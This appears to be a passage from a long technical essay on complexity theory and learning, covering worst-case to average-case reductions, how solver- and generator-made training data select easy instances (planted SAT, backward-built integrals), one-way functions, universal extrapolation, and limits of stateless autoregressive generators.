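The proof shows how a random self-reduction for 3-SAT would let someone prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction makes ten queries, and a sceptic runs it 10,000 times on the formula. The sceptic sends the resulting formulas to a prover with unlimited computing power, which must supply a satisfying assignment for every formula it claims is satisfiable. The prover can therefore lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The sceptic accepts only if all 10,000 runs output "unsatisfiable" for the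 original formula.

If the original formula is satisfiable, the prover has to lie at least once in nearly every run, so it must tell about 1,000 lies in at least one of the ten query positions. If the sceptic knows that 30 per cent of the random formulas in that position are satisfiable, it will expect about 3,000 of the 10,000 to be satisfiable, give or take 50 or so. The prover can admit to only about 2,000, so the sceptic rejects the proof.

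The sceptic can know these percentages in advance because each query's distribution depends only on the formula's size. Given these percentages, unsatisfiable formulas of every size would have short, checkable proofs, which by a known theorem implies the collapse.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) removed the condition that the queries' distribution not depend on the instance. Without that condition, the sceptic doesn't know how many of the queries should be satisfiable. To estimate this, the sceptic hides one query among many random formulas, of which a known percentage are satisfiable, so that the prover can't tell which answer to falsify. Their result covers non-adaptive reductions from an NP-complete problem to any problem in NP under any samplable distribution, and also to inverting one-way functions. It applies to black-box reductions, which must work with any program that is right often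 enough, however it finds its answers.

These theorems don't show that random 3-SAT is easy, and they don't extend to every problem about formulas. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that problems complete for the class ⊕P, such as deciding whether a formula has an odd number of satisfying assignments, have random self-reductions. Later queries in these reductions may depend on earlier answers.

A weaker connection holds for NP-complete problems. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved that if no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-complete problems in the worst case, every efficient algorithm has a samplable distribution on which it often errs. Someone could therefore generate formulas that a given efficient predictor often gets wrong. But the distribution may be different for each predictor, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular solver's log is hard to predict.

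### Hirahara's results and later work

Non-black-box reductions are one way around the barrier, because they can use the fact that the average-case program is efficient. Hirahara (2018), in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP*, gave the first such reduction. It concerns time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a time limit.

*Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) shows that if some problem in UP can't be solved in time 2^O(n/log n) in the worst case, then some problem in NP is hard on average under a samplable distribution. Here n is the length of the instance in bits, and UP contains the NP problems whose "yes" instances have exactly one valid certificate. The proof supposes that an efficient average-case algorithm exists and applies it to its own computation roughly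 log n times. If each application squares the running time, n² becomes n⁴, then n⁸. The total running time stays within the bound only because the algorithm is efficient to begin with.

This assumption has to rest on the hardness of some problem other than 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula n bits long has only roughly n/log n variables, few enough for exhaustive search to finish within Hirahara's time bound. The assumption is also much stronger than P ≠ NP, so Heuristica, the world in which NP is hard only in the worst case, remains possible.

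Hirahara's theorem rules out only average-case algorithms that never give a wrong answer, so an efficient predictor that occasionally errs might still succeed on the same problem. The theorem also doesn't imply that the formulas in any ordinary log are hard.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, asked the same question about the whole polynomial hierarchy: if every problem in it is easy on average, must every problem in it be easy in the worst case? They proved that this is equivalent to a question about two ways of estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

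Consider two tasks that involve strings of 1,000 digits and a time limit of a million steps. The easier task is to distinguish strings that some short program can print within the limit from strings that no program of about the same length can print even in a trillion steps. The harder task replaces the trillion steps with two million, so the two groups are much closer together. In both tasks, the programs may consult an oracle for any problem in the hierarchy. The easier task can be solved efficiently exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the harder task can be solved efficiently exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case.

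To connect the average case with the worst case, theorists would therefore have to turn any efficient method for the easier task into one for the harder task. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that no argument can do this if it would still work when every program had access to an arbitrary oracle. This rules out many standard techniques in complexity theory.

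## Where solved examples come from, and how that selects easy ones

A training set can consist mostly of easy instances even if the problem's typical instances are hard, because an instance can be included only once someone has its answer. People usually get answers by running a solver and keeping the instances it finishes, by choosing an answer first and building an instance around it, or by altering a solved instance in ways that don't change its answer.

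### Solvers with a time limit

A solver that might run for years needs a time limit, and the simplest way to deal with unfinished runs is to discard them. *ACCORD* (2025), which trains a model to write out solutions to optimisation problems, discarded knapsack instances that took longer than 180 seconds. *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a benchmark that other researchers had selected from public libraries. They kept only instances for which a standard solver found some solution within two hours, which left 25 training and 66 test instances.

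A time limit can also bias the answers. Suppose a program looks for satisfying assignments of 40-variable formulas by checking assignments in order from 000...0, and its owner stops each run after 2^30 checks (about a billion). The first 2^30 assignments are exactly those that begin with ten zeros, so every logged answer begins with ten zeros. The program never logs "none", because it would first have to check all 2^40 assignments. A predictor could get the first ten digits of every logged answer right without reading the formula.

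If the time limit is polynomial in the size of the formula, the solver answers every formula in the log in polynomial time. Premise 2, that Q is hard, is then false for the logged formulas, even if 3-SAT is hard in general, so NP-hardness is no longer a reason to expect them to be difficult. They may still be difficult for a network, because a solver running at a billion steps a second takes 600 billion steps in ten minutes, and a network that answers immediately does far fewer steps in sequence.

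Drawing random formulas and using a solver to pick out the satisfiable ones has the same limitation. *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* points out that this method can't produce formulas that exhaustive-search solvers can't solve. *FrontierCO* (2025) includes a set of hard optimisation problems, many with no known optimal solution, so those can't serve as examples of optimal answers.

Some recent studies explicitly select easier instances for training. *Learning to Rank Propagators in Constraint Programming* (2026) trains a model to choose the order in which a solver applies its deduction rules. An instance on which every order times out doesn't show which order is faster, so it is useful only for testing. The model was trained on the easiest 70 per cent of instances of each kind and tested on the hardest 15 per cent. The paper warns that the results don't estimate performance on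 the full range of instances.

*Learning How to Cube* (2026) trains a model to split difficult formulas into smaller cases. For supervised training, it set aside 42 satisfiable and 42 unsatisfiable formulas that a solver solved in under 0.4 seconds, but only two hard formulas of each kind. By contrast, a standard solver did not solve 34 per cent of the test formulas within 24 hours.

### Planted answers

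A generator makes a planted instance of 3-SAT by picking a random assignment, drawing random clauses, and keeping only those that the assignment satisfies. Each clause takes little work however large the formula is, and the generator records the hidden assignment as the answer. If the formula has other satisfying assignments, a solver might print one of those instead.

Choosing a hidden assignment and then generating random clauses that it satisfies tends to produce easy formulas. Jia, Moore and Strain explain in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that this happens because most entries are true under the hidden assignment. A clause's three entries have eight possible patterns of true and false, and the generator excludes only the all-false pattern. The other seven patterns contain 21 entries, 12 of which are true, so an entry is true under the hidden assignment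 4/7 of the time.

A predictor can therefore guess 1 for each variable that appears more often without a negation than with one, and 0 for the rest. Random formulas are hardest for known programs at 4.27 clauses per variable. At that ratio, each variable appears in about 13 clauses, and the guess matches the hidden value about 70 per cent of the time. At 20 clauses per variable, it matches about 87 per cent of the time.

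An earlier generator removed this clue by hiding both an assignment and its opposite, so that exactly half of the entries agree with each. Jia and colleagues report that the resulting formulas seemed as hard for backtracking programs as ordinary random ones, but that WalkSAT, a local search program, solved them in polynomial time. Planted instances can also stay hard for every known method, and Abadi, Allender and colleagues define generators with this aim in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*.

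Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, observe that a generator, unlike a solver, only has to solve instances it makes itself. It is harder to make solved instances that approximately follow a given distribution. The paper proves that one kind of randomised generator can do this only for problems in co-AM, which extends coNP by letting the checker toss coins and question a prover. If an NP-complete problem were in co-AM, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

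A generator can also plant a contradiction. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) makes satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas without a solver, and matches some of their statistics to an existing benchmark. It builds each unsatisfiable formula by surrounding a contradiction with filler clauses. With more generated training data, a network's assignments satisfied more of the clauses in the benchmark's test formulas, so the training partly carried over. But matching a benchmark's statistics doesn't guarantee that the generated formulas are equally hard.

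### Rewriting solved instances

Renaming the variables of a formula or shuffling its clauses doesn't change whether it is satisfiable. Neither does deleting a clause from a satisfiable formula or adding one to an unsatisfiable formula. But a generator that often makes these last two changes will produce short satisfiable formulas and long unsatisfiable ones, and a predictor could get the label from the length.

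*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) tested a network trained on rewritten instances of a database problem, deciding whether one query contains another. A query returns everything in a database that fits a pattern. One query contains another if it returns everything the other returns, whatever is in the database. For example, "people who wrote to somebody" contains "people who wrote to themselves". The problem is NP-complete for the queries in this study, which join several conditions with "and".

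They drew random pairs of queries with about even odds of containment and labelled them with a theorem prover, which can take exponential time. They then made 99 more pairs from each one by rewriting it, which takes linear time. If the second query contained the first, a rewrite could add a condition to the first or delete one from the second. If it didn't, a rewrite could add a condition to the second. Other rewrites shuffled the conditions, merged variables or split them.

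Yehuda and colleagues trained five recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, on 15 million pairs each. The networks averaged 94.2 per cent accuracy on 500,000 new pairs from the same procedure, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

They then used a solver to label two other test sets. One consisted of all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query had two conditions. Accuracy was lower here, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90 per cent. The other set had 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in the first query and eight in the second, and about as many positive as negative pairs. Accuracy on this set was lower still. (The paper shows both results in a bar chart without exact values.)

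Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit a property of the generation method, but they don't identify it. It may be length, because the rewrites lengthen the first query in positive pairs and the second in negative ones. But the drop could also have come from other differences between the test sets and the training data. The full set had a very different share of positive pairs, and every pair in the balanced set was of the largest size used in training. Either difference could reduce accuracy even if the training data contained no shortcut for predicting the labels.

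### The generator's random bits as a certificate

Yehuda and colleagues also proved a theorem about any polynomial-time program that uses random bits to print instances of an NP-hard problem, each with its correct yes-or-no label. Telling the program's yes instances from its no instances is in both NP and coNP, so it is not NP-hard if NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The proof uses the random bits as a certificate. Suppose a generator starts with a coin toss. On heads, it picks an assignment and prints a formula that the assignment satisfies, labelled "satisfiable". On tails, it writes all eight possible clauses on three variables, which together rule out every assignment, hides them among random clauses, and prints the formula labelled "unsatisfiable". Anyone can check a label by rerunning the generator on the same random bits and confirming that it prints the same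 formula and label. The rerun takes polynomial time and uses polynomially many bits, so each label has a short certificate that is easy to check.

If a reduction could translate every 3-SAT formula into an instance that the generator can print, the random bits would also certify the answer for every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones, and NP would equal coNP. For the same reason, no efficient generator can print every 3-SAT formula with its correct label unless NP equals coNP. Drawing random clauses can produce any formula, but not its label.

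### What "easier" leaves open

The predictor is given the formula but not the random bits, and a short certificate can be very hard to find. For example, the factorisation 8633 = 89 × 97 proves that 8633 has a factor between 2 and 90 but none between 2 and 80, so questions of this kind are in both NP and coNP. A generator can multiply two enormous primes, choose k, and immediately label the question of whether the product has a factor between 2 and k, but no published method can factor such a product in a reasonable time. These questions can be translated into 3-SAT formulas, so a generator of labelled formulas can satisfy the theorem and still produce formulas that are probably intractable.

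The theorem also gives no estimate of how many formulas a generator misses, which could be a tiny fraction of the total. Conversely, a generator might be able to print many hard formulas, but with such low probability that none appears in training.

The theorem doesn't cover logs from a solver with no time limit, because nobody can quickly rerun the process that produced the labels. It also covers only yes-or-no labels. If a generator plants a satisfying assignment in every formula, the label is always "satisfiable", but finding a satisfying assignment may still be hard.

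Yehuda and colleagues argue that efficient generators produce an easier problem, while accurate solvers are too slow to label enough instances of the original one. They say that their result doesn't limit what networks can learn, but they also write that a model trained on data from such generators doesn't learn to solve or approximate the full problem. The second claim goes beyond their proof, because a network could in principle learn a general method from easy examples, although testing it on examples from the same generator couldn't show that it had.

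Yehuda and colleagues constructed an extreme, artificial problem in which every efficient generator produces instances whose labels are easy to predict. The problem starts from a set of strings that efficient programs almost never produce. Each instance is a binary digit followed by a string.

| First digit | Is the rest in S? | Correct label | How often an efficient generator prints it |
|---|---|---|---|
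| 1 | no | yes | often |
| 0 | no | no | often |
| 0 | yes | yes | almost never |
| 1 | yes | no | almost never |

A predictor can read only the first digit and almost always be right on long instances from any efficient generator. Yet the full problem is at least as hard as recognising members of S, a task that Yehuda and colleagues state is NP-hard.

That last claim is doubtful. The appendix shows that efficient programs almost never print members of S, but it doesn't prove that S is NP-hard. The two properties appear to conflict. If S were NP-hard, a reduction would translate every satisfiable formula into a member of S, so a program could plant a satisfiable formula, translate it, and print a member of S every time. The reduction could avoid this only by turning planted formulas into very short strings, but then a lookup table would be enough to recognise those formulas as satisfiable.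 The construction shows how a label can leak, but it probably doesn't work for an NP-hard problem if some planted formulas are hard to recognise.

### Integrals built backwards

Symbolic integration means finding a formula whose derivative is a given expression. Differentiating is mechanical, but integrating can require a long search, and some expressions have no integral in terms of the usual functions. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers on solved integrals from three generators. The forward generator passed random expressions to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, and discarded those that SymPy couldn't integrate. The backward generator generated a random answer and differentiated it to get the problem, which amounts to planting. The third used integration by parts to derive new solved integrals from existing ones.

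Forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50, while backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. The table gives the percentage of test integrals for which at least one of a network's 50 best guesses was right.

| Training data | Forward tests | Backward tests | By-parts tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
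| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Lample and Charton explain that a network trained only on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is false for the forward data.

The dispute is about Lample and Charton's comparison of their network with commercial software. On 500 backward problems, the network's first guess was right 98.4 per cent of the time, while Mathematica solved 84 per cent with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Lample and Charton concluded that their network outperformed such software. Timeouts caused only about a fifth of Mathematica's failures, so they explain little of the gap.

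Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but the claim overstated. All 500 problems were long expressions with much shorter integrals, which he considered a very special class. One of his examples of how derivatives grow is sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), whose derivative is

cos(sin(sin(sin(x)))) · cos(sin(sin(x))) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(x)

The first factor contains the whole answer, with only the outermost sin changed to cos. Davis also suspected that the network relied on the fixed order in which a differentiation program prints such factors, though nobody had tested this.

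The data also left out whole types of problem. The expression sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) always equals 1, so its integral is x, but neither backward generation nor integration by parts could produce this example. Also missing were expressions with no integral in terms of the usual functions, which include most complicated random expressions. The network would still give a wrong answer for these, while Mathematica would presumably give up or time out. Davis narrows the claim to say that the network outperforms Mathematica on enormously complex functions of one variable that have much smaller integrals.

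His version fits the evidence better. High accuracy on backward problems shows that the network can undo differentiation on expressions that a differentiation program produced, and the table shows how poorly this ability carries over to forward problems. But discarding unsolved problems didn't strictly limit the network to what the solver could do. Lample and Charton found that their forward-trained network could integrate some expressions that SymPy couldn't, such as x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1, whose integral is x² tan(x) + x. The network still solved only 17.2 per cent of the backward tests, while SymPy solved about 30 per cent.

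Later work found further problems with the data. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, report an analysis in which up to 74 per cent of the test expressions differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) criticised the mismatch in length between problems and answers and proposed a new generator based on classical integration theory. Shafiq and colleagues note that better generators solve only part of the problem and that the field still needs independent tests. When researchers trained networks on data from the old and new generators to choose among Maple's integration methods, weaknesses still appeared on an independent test set.

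Shafiq and colleagues describe similar biases elsewhere in computer algebra. One algorithm for systems of polynomial inequalities runs much faster with some variable orderings than with others, and researchers train models to choose the ordering. In the three-variable problems of a widely used benchmark, one of the six possible orderings is best far more often than the rest, so a model can do well by favouring it.

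They also discuss networks that compute Gröbner bases, which are simplified forms of systems of polynomial equations. To make training data, researchers generate a random basis and work backwards to a more complicated system with that basis. The relative lengths of the systems and bases are biased, as they were for the integrals. The network's output is harder to check than an integral, because it is easy to verify that the output is a Gröbner basis but not that it is the basis of the original system.

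## One-way functions: when an easily run process is hard to predict

Networks learned to integrate functions that were made by differentiating the answers, and these derivatives often contain large parts of the answers. A one-way function, by contrast, is easy to compute but hard to invert on random outputs. The imitation argument takes its strongest average-case form when a log pairs such a function's outputs with their inputs, because finding the input is hard for nearly every record.

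More exactly, f is one-way if a polynomial-time program computes f(x) for every x, but every polynomial-time randomised program that receives f(x) for a random x almost always fails to find an input with that output. "Almost always" means that, for every constant c, the success rate stays below 1/nᶜ once the input length n is large enough. Any input that f maps to the same output counts as a success, even if it isn't x.

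No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, name the best-known candidates, which rely on the difficulty of factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. A large enough quantum computer would break the first two.

Suppose a program picks a random x, applies a one-way function f, and records f(x) followed by x. To predict this record from left to right, a predictor has to recover x from f(x). If it gave the recorded x a probability of at least 1 per cent on average, anyone could invert f at least 1 per cent of the time by giving the predictor an output of f, sampling what comes next, and applying f to check the result. So if f is one-way, no efficient predictor can maintain that average as the length of x grows.

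A predictor with a low loss on these records would be solving the problem, but the same proof shows that no efficient predictor reaches a low loss on long records.

The idea also applies to the planted formulas of the previous section. Liu and Pass credit Impagliazzo with the observation that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficient program can print hard instances of an NP problem together with their certificates. The function from such a program's coin tosses to the printed instance is one-way, because anyone who could find coin tosses that produce the instance could rerun the program with them and read off a certificate.

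### Products and hashes

Suppose a writer picks two different two-digit primes at random and prints their product, then the smaller prime, then the larger:

`3127 53 59`

Writing this line takes one multiplication. A predictor that has read 3127 can narrow down the next number with little computation. The larger prime is at most 97, so the smaller one is at least 3127/97, or about 32.2. The smaller one is also below the square root of 3127, about 55.9. The only primes in this range are 37, 41, 43, 47 and 53. Trying each in turn shows that 3127 = 53 × 59.

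With 300-digit primes, the multiplication is still almost instant, but there are about 1.3 × 10^297 such primes, and the same bounds leave far too many to try. Better factoring methods exist, but the published ones also fail at this size.

If the writer prints the primes first, the line becomes

`53 59 3127`

The predictor now only has to spread its probability over the possible primes and then multiply. Testing whether a number is prime is easy even with 300 digits, so the task is no longer hard.

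A line contains the same amount of information whether the product or the primes come first. There are 21 two-digit primes and therefore 210 equally likely pairs, so the lowest possible loss is log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits per line. All of this uncertainty lies in whichever comes first, because the product and the primes determine each other. A predictor with unlimited computation would do equally well on both logs, but an efficient one would do well only on the log that puts the primes first.

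Yudkowsky's other list, in which each line gives a hash and then the text, differs because several texts can share a hash. An ideal predictor would divide its probability among all the texts with that hash that the writer might have chosen. How hard this is depends on how the writer chooses. If every text consists of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, and a machine that hashed a billion of them a second would need about 600 billion years to try them all. But if the writer picks from the 10,000 most common passwords, a table of 10,000 hashes is enough to predict every line. The definition of a one-way function assumes a random input, so it doesn't imply that the password list is hard to predict.

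### Predicting every efficient source

In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin's *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* considered a more general task called universal extrapolation. A source is any polynomial-time program that turns coin tosses into text. Given the beginning of a text from the source, the task is to print each possible continuation with nearly the same probability as the source would, for all but a small share of beginnings. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that every source has an efficient program that does this if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

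One direction follows from the records above. If f is one-way, a program that prints f(x) and then x is an efficient source, but an extrapolator given f(x) would have to invert f by printing an input that maps to f(x).

For the other direction, suppose that there are no one-way functions, and take any source. An efficient predictor can then work as follows:

1. Define a function that maps the source's coin tosses to the first i tokens of its text. This function is easy to compute, since it only requires running the source.
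2. Invert the function on the i tokens in the log, to get coin tosses that would have produced them.
3. Run the source on those coin tosses and print the tokens that come next.

In the second step, the predictor has to pick at random, with nearly equal chances, among all the sequences of coin tosses that could have produced the output so far. An ordinary inverter only has to find one of them. Suppose a source tosses three coins and prints the number of heads, followed by the result of the first toss. After "2", the tosses could have been HHT, HTH or THH, so the next symbol is H two times in three. An inverter that always returned HHT would predict H every time. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had proved in 1989 that if no one-way functions exist, efficient programs can also do this random sampling. By repeating the procedure and counting the results, the predictor can estimate the probability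 of each likely next token.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as "reverse sampling" the randomness behind an output. The method doesn't depend on what the source computes. For example, if the source plants a satisfying assignment in a formula, the predictor recovers coin tosses that lead to the same formula and reads a satisfying assignment from them.

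Universal extrapolation is possible in the three of Impagliazzo's five worlds that lack one-way functions. In one of these, Pessiland, some NP problems are still hard on average. A solver that spent exponential time on instances of these problems might write an unpredictable log, because it is not an efficient source.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when a particular problem is mildly hard on average. The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit, such as n² steps for a string of n binary digits. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient program gets the length wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings. Universal extrapolation is therefore impossible under exactly the same condition.

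The method above assumes that the predictor knows the source's program, whereas a trained network has only the source's output. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) define a stricter task, in which one algorithm must extrapolate every source with a short enough program, given enough of its text but not the program. An efficient algorithm for this task would also rule out one-way functions. The survey adds that this result is compatible with the success of machine learning. The guarantees it studies cover arbitrary polynomial-size circuits, and no deployed learning algorithm is known to meet them.

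### Imitating someone who holds a secret

Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006) applied the same idea to a party whose behaviour changes over time. Alice and Bob share a secret, and Eve watches them exchange messages. Bob's replies depend on the secret, his own coin tosses and what has happened so far. After a while Eve takes Bob's place, and she succeeds if Alice can't tell the difference.

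With unlimited computation, Eve could consider every secret that fits what she has seen and weight each by its probability. Whenever her prediction differs much from that of someone who knows the secret, Bob's next message tends to reveal something about the secret. But the secret contains limited information. If it is 128 bits long, Eve's average total loss exceeds that of someone who knows it by at most 128 bits, however long she watches. Over 12,800 messages, this is at most 0.01 bits per message. Naor and Rothblum bound the number of messages Eve has to observe in terms of the secret's entropy, which is its uncertainty in bits.

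They proved that without one-way functions, an efficient Eve can impersonate any efficient Bob nearly as well as an Eve with unlimited computing power could. She picks a random secret that fits the conversation so far and replies as Bob would if he held it. If one-way functions exist, she can fail even against a very simple Bob. For example, Bob could answer each of Alice's questions by applying a secret-key function whose outputs look like fresh coin tosses to anyone without the key.

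A solver can behave like Bob. Suppose a satisfiability program makes random choices during its search, using digits from a generator that its owner started from a secret seed months ago. Each answer then depends on the seed and on how many digits the earlier runs used up. If the generator is cryptographically strong, an efficient predictor can't work out which of several satisfying assignments the program will print next, even if every formula is trivial to satisfy. The predictor's excess loss would be evidence about the generator and would have no bearing on the difficulty of 3-SAT. (Many ordinary programs use weaker generators, whose future output an expert can often reconstruct from enough past output.)

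### Private memory

The writer of the prime list remembers the two primes while printing their product. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies text generators with little or no memory of this kind. It models a generator as a series of polynomial-size circuits, one for each token. Each circuit receives all the text so far, fresh coin tosses, and k bits of private state from the previous circuit. A generator with k = 0 is stateless.

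An ordinary language model is stateless in this sense. It may store intermediate results from earlier tokens to save time, but the text fully determines those results. The formal model allows a generator to be trained in any way and to have any number of layers, as long as its circuits stay polynomial in size.

Arnon and colleagues credit Wu with observing in 2023 that a stateless generator can't print a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. They extend this to every one-way function f. Their proof uses the generator as an inverter by giving it f(x) as the text so far and letting it complete the record. If the generator's excess loss relative to the true records were at most log₂ n bits, the inverter would succeed with probability at least 1/n.

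They also show that a stateless generator can approximate one with k bits of private state, using computation that grows roughly like 2^k. To choose the next token, the stateless generator has to estimate which state the original would be in. It runs the original's first step many times and keeps the states from the runs that produced the actual first token. It estimates each state's probability from how often that state appears, with a small allowance for states that never came up. It then draws new states from these estimates, runs the second step from each, keeps the runs that produced the actual second token, and repeats the process up to the current position.

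The proof uses about 26 billion runs at each step for 100 tokens from an alphabet of 64 symbols, with 10 bits of state and a permitted total excess loss of 0.1 bits. Each further bit of state doubles the number of runs. That number stays polynomial if k, the number of bits of state, grows only like the logarithm of the text's length. But a 300-digit prime takes about 1,000 bits to store, which makes the factor of 2^k about 10^301.

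Some growth of this kind is unavoidable for any method that estimates the state's distribution from independent samples. Arnon and colleagues prove that, with k bits of state, such a method can need at least 3/8 of 2^k samples to bring its expected error down to a quarter of a bit. For example, 10 bits allow 1,024 states, which can be arranged in 512 pairs so that only one state in each pair ever occurs. Each sample reveals the right state for only one pair, and any pair that hasn't come up remains a 50/50 guess, so reaching that error takes at least 384 samples. They note that this isn't a lower bound on the size of every circuit. For example, the best known factoring methods need far fewer than 2^1,000 steps for a product of two 300-digit primes, though still too many to be practical.

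Private memory would not help a predictor to predict a log. A generator with private memory can choose its own primes and remember them, but somebody else chose the products in the log. A predictor that could store a million bits between tokens would still have to factor each product to predict what follows.

### Inserting tokens anywhere

Printing from right to left would make the prime list easy, but no fixed order works for every source. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Each new digit looks like a coin toss to an efficient observer, whatever fixed order the digits appear in. But the string contains no more randomness than its seed, so a perfect predictor could do better. Arnon and colleagues prove that no efficient generator with at most logarithmic private state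 can reproduce such strings almost exactly in any order fixed in advance.

A generator that can insert each new token at any position is more powerful. In 2019 Stern and colleagues introduced a language model of this kind, the Insertion Transformer. To produce the record (f(x), x), such a generator writes x first and then inserts the digits of f(x) in front of it, recomputing them from x as it goes, so it needs no private memory and makes no errors.

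More surprisingly, if one-way functions exist, insertion can also produce the output of some pseudorandom generators. The construction hides the seed in the text while the text is still unfinished. With a 100-digit seed, it goes as follows:

1. Write 10,000 random binary digits in 100 groups of 100. Each group supplies one digit of the seed, which is 0 if the group has an even number of 1s and 1 if it has an odd number.
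2. Use the seed to compute 20,000 pseudorandom digits and append them one at a time, recalculating the seed from the text at each step.
3. Insert a new random digit beside each of the original 10,000, on the left or right according to a coin toss.

The finished string has 40,000 digits. If a pair reads "10", a reader can't tell which digit was there first, and one such pair is enough to hide whether its group had an even or odd number of 1s. The chance that a group has no such pair, because all 100 of its pairs consist of equal digits, is 1 in 2^100. The generator could therefore read the seed when it needed it, but a reader can't recover the seed from the final text. This depends on choosing left or right at random. If the new digits were placed in a fixed order, such as always on the right, anyone who knew the order could pick out the original digits and compute the seed.

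Assuming that some one-way functions are extremely hard to invert, Arnon and colleagues construct a source that is easy to run but that no efficient stateless generator can imitate, even with insertions. The source uses an enormous alphabet of tokens, and the researchers don't know whether the alphabet has to be that large.

A generator that makes up both the formula and the assignment can benefit from choosing which to produce first. A predictor that replaces a solver does not have that choice, because the user supplies the formula and the predictor must find an assignment for it.

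### Which records hide a cheap forward process

If one-way functions exist, at least one efficient source is unpredictable. Liu and Pass note that the failure of universal extrapolation guarantees only one such source, which may be artificial. Levin's universal one-way function is an extreme example. It uses part of an n-bit input to select a program about log n bits long, then runs that program on the rest. If any one-way function exists, about one in n inputs selects a program for it, which is enough to make the combined function hard to invert reliably. A record of the function's inputs and outputs would come almost entirely from random short programs.

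A solver, by contrast, takes in f(x) and prints x, so it inverts f. If it does this in polynomial time for most random x, then f is not one-way, and a predictor could match the log by running the solver's program. If the solver takes exponential time, its log doesn't come from an efficient source, so the theorem on universal extrapolation doesn't apply. Such a log may still be hard to predict, but only if the solver's instances are hard on average. The existence of one-way functions doesn't show that for timetables, because the timetabling office starts from lists of courses and rooms, without knowing a valid timetable in advance.

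The hardness of one-way functions is relevant to records whose writer knew the answer first. Among these, planted formulas, which are built around a chosen satisfying assignment, are the closest to a solver's log. *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* describes how to use hard planted formulas for identification. A user receives a secret satisfying assignment to a published formula, and can later prove their identity because nobody else can find an assignment that satisfies it. The paper also gives a generator that is secure against efficient attackers if any generator is.

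Knowing the answer first is not enough to make a record hard, as the backward integrals and the simplest planted formulas showed.

Cryptographic systems produce many records that seem hard to predict, but they depend on keeping half of each record secret. People publish their public keys but not the matching private keys. Public text will therefore contain many outputs of presumed one-way functions and far fewer of the corresponding inputs.

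A decryption program is a solver that can write its log quickly even though the log is hard to predict. It takes in encrypted messages and uses a secret key to print the originals. Anyone who had the key could predict every line with no more work than the program does. A network could in principle store the key in its adjustable numbers, but training would have to find the key from the log, and cryptographers design encryption to prevent anyone from recovering the key that way.

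## Hard to compute and hard to learn from examples

A decryption program that has its key can easily compute the answers, but learning from the program's log how to compute them is hard. People often confuse the two kinds of difficulty because, when a network fails to imitate a program, the failure looks the same whether no network of that size could give the answers or one could and training didn't find it.

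Theorists usually study learning in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner is given a class of functions, one of which produced the data. It receives random inputs with that function's outputs and must produce a program, called the hypothesis, that predicts the outputs for new inputs from the same distribution. The hypothesis may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of the inputs, and the learner may fail to produce such a hypothesis with probability up to δ. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ for every distribution.

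The hypothesis must also run in polynomial time. Otherwise, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, every class would be easy to learn, because the learner could leave all the computation to the hypothesis. For example, someone who has the solver's source code has a perfect imitator without any training, but running it takes as long as running the solver.

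### Secret keys and cube roots

A pseudorandom function is quick to compute for anyone who has its secret key. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even if the program chooses the inputs. Such functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

Blanc and colleagues credit Valiant with observing that this definition already makes pseudorandom functions impossible to learn efficiently. Suppose each output is one binary digit, and an efficient learner could predict 51 per cent of new outputs correctly. We could train it on some outputs and test it on 100,000 others. On real coin tosses, it would score 50 per cent, give or take about 0.16 percentage points, so a score of 51 per cent would show that the outputs weren't coin tosses. The definition rules out any such test. A predictor trained on this log would therefore have a loss close to 1 bit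 per record, while a program with the key would have no loss.

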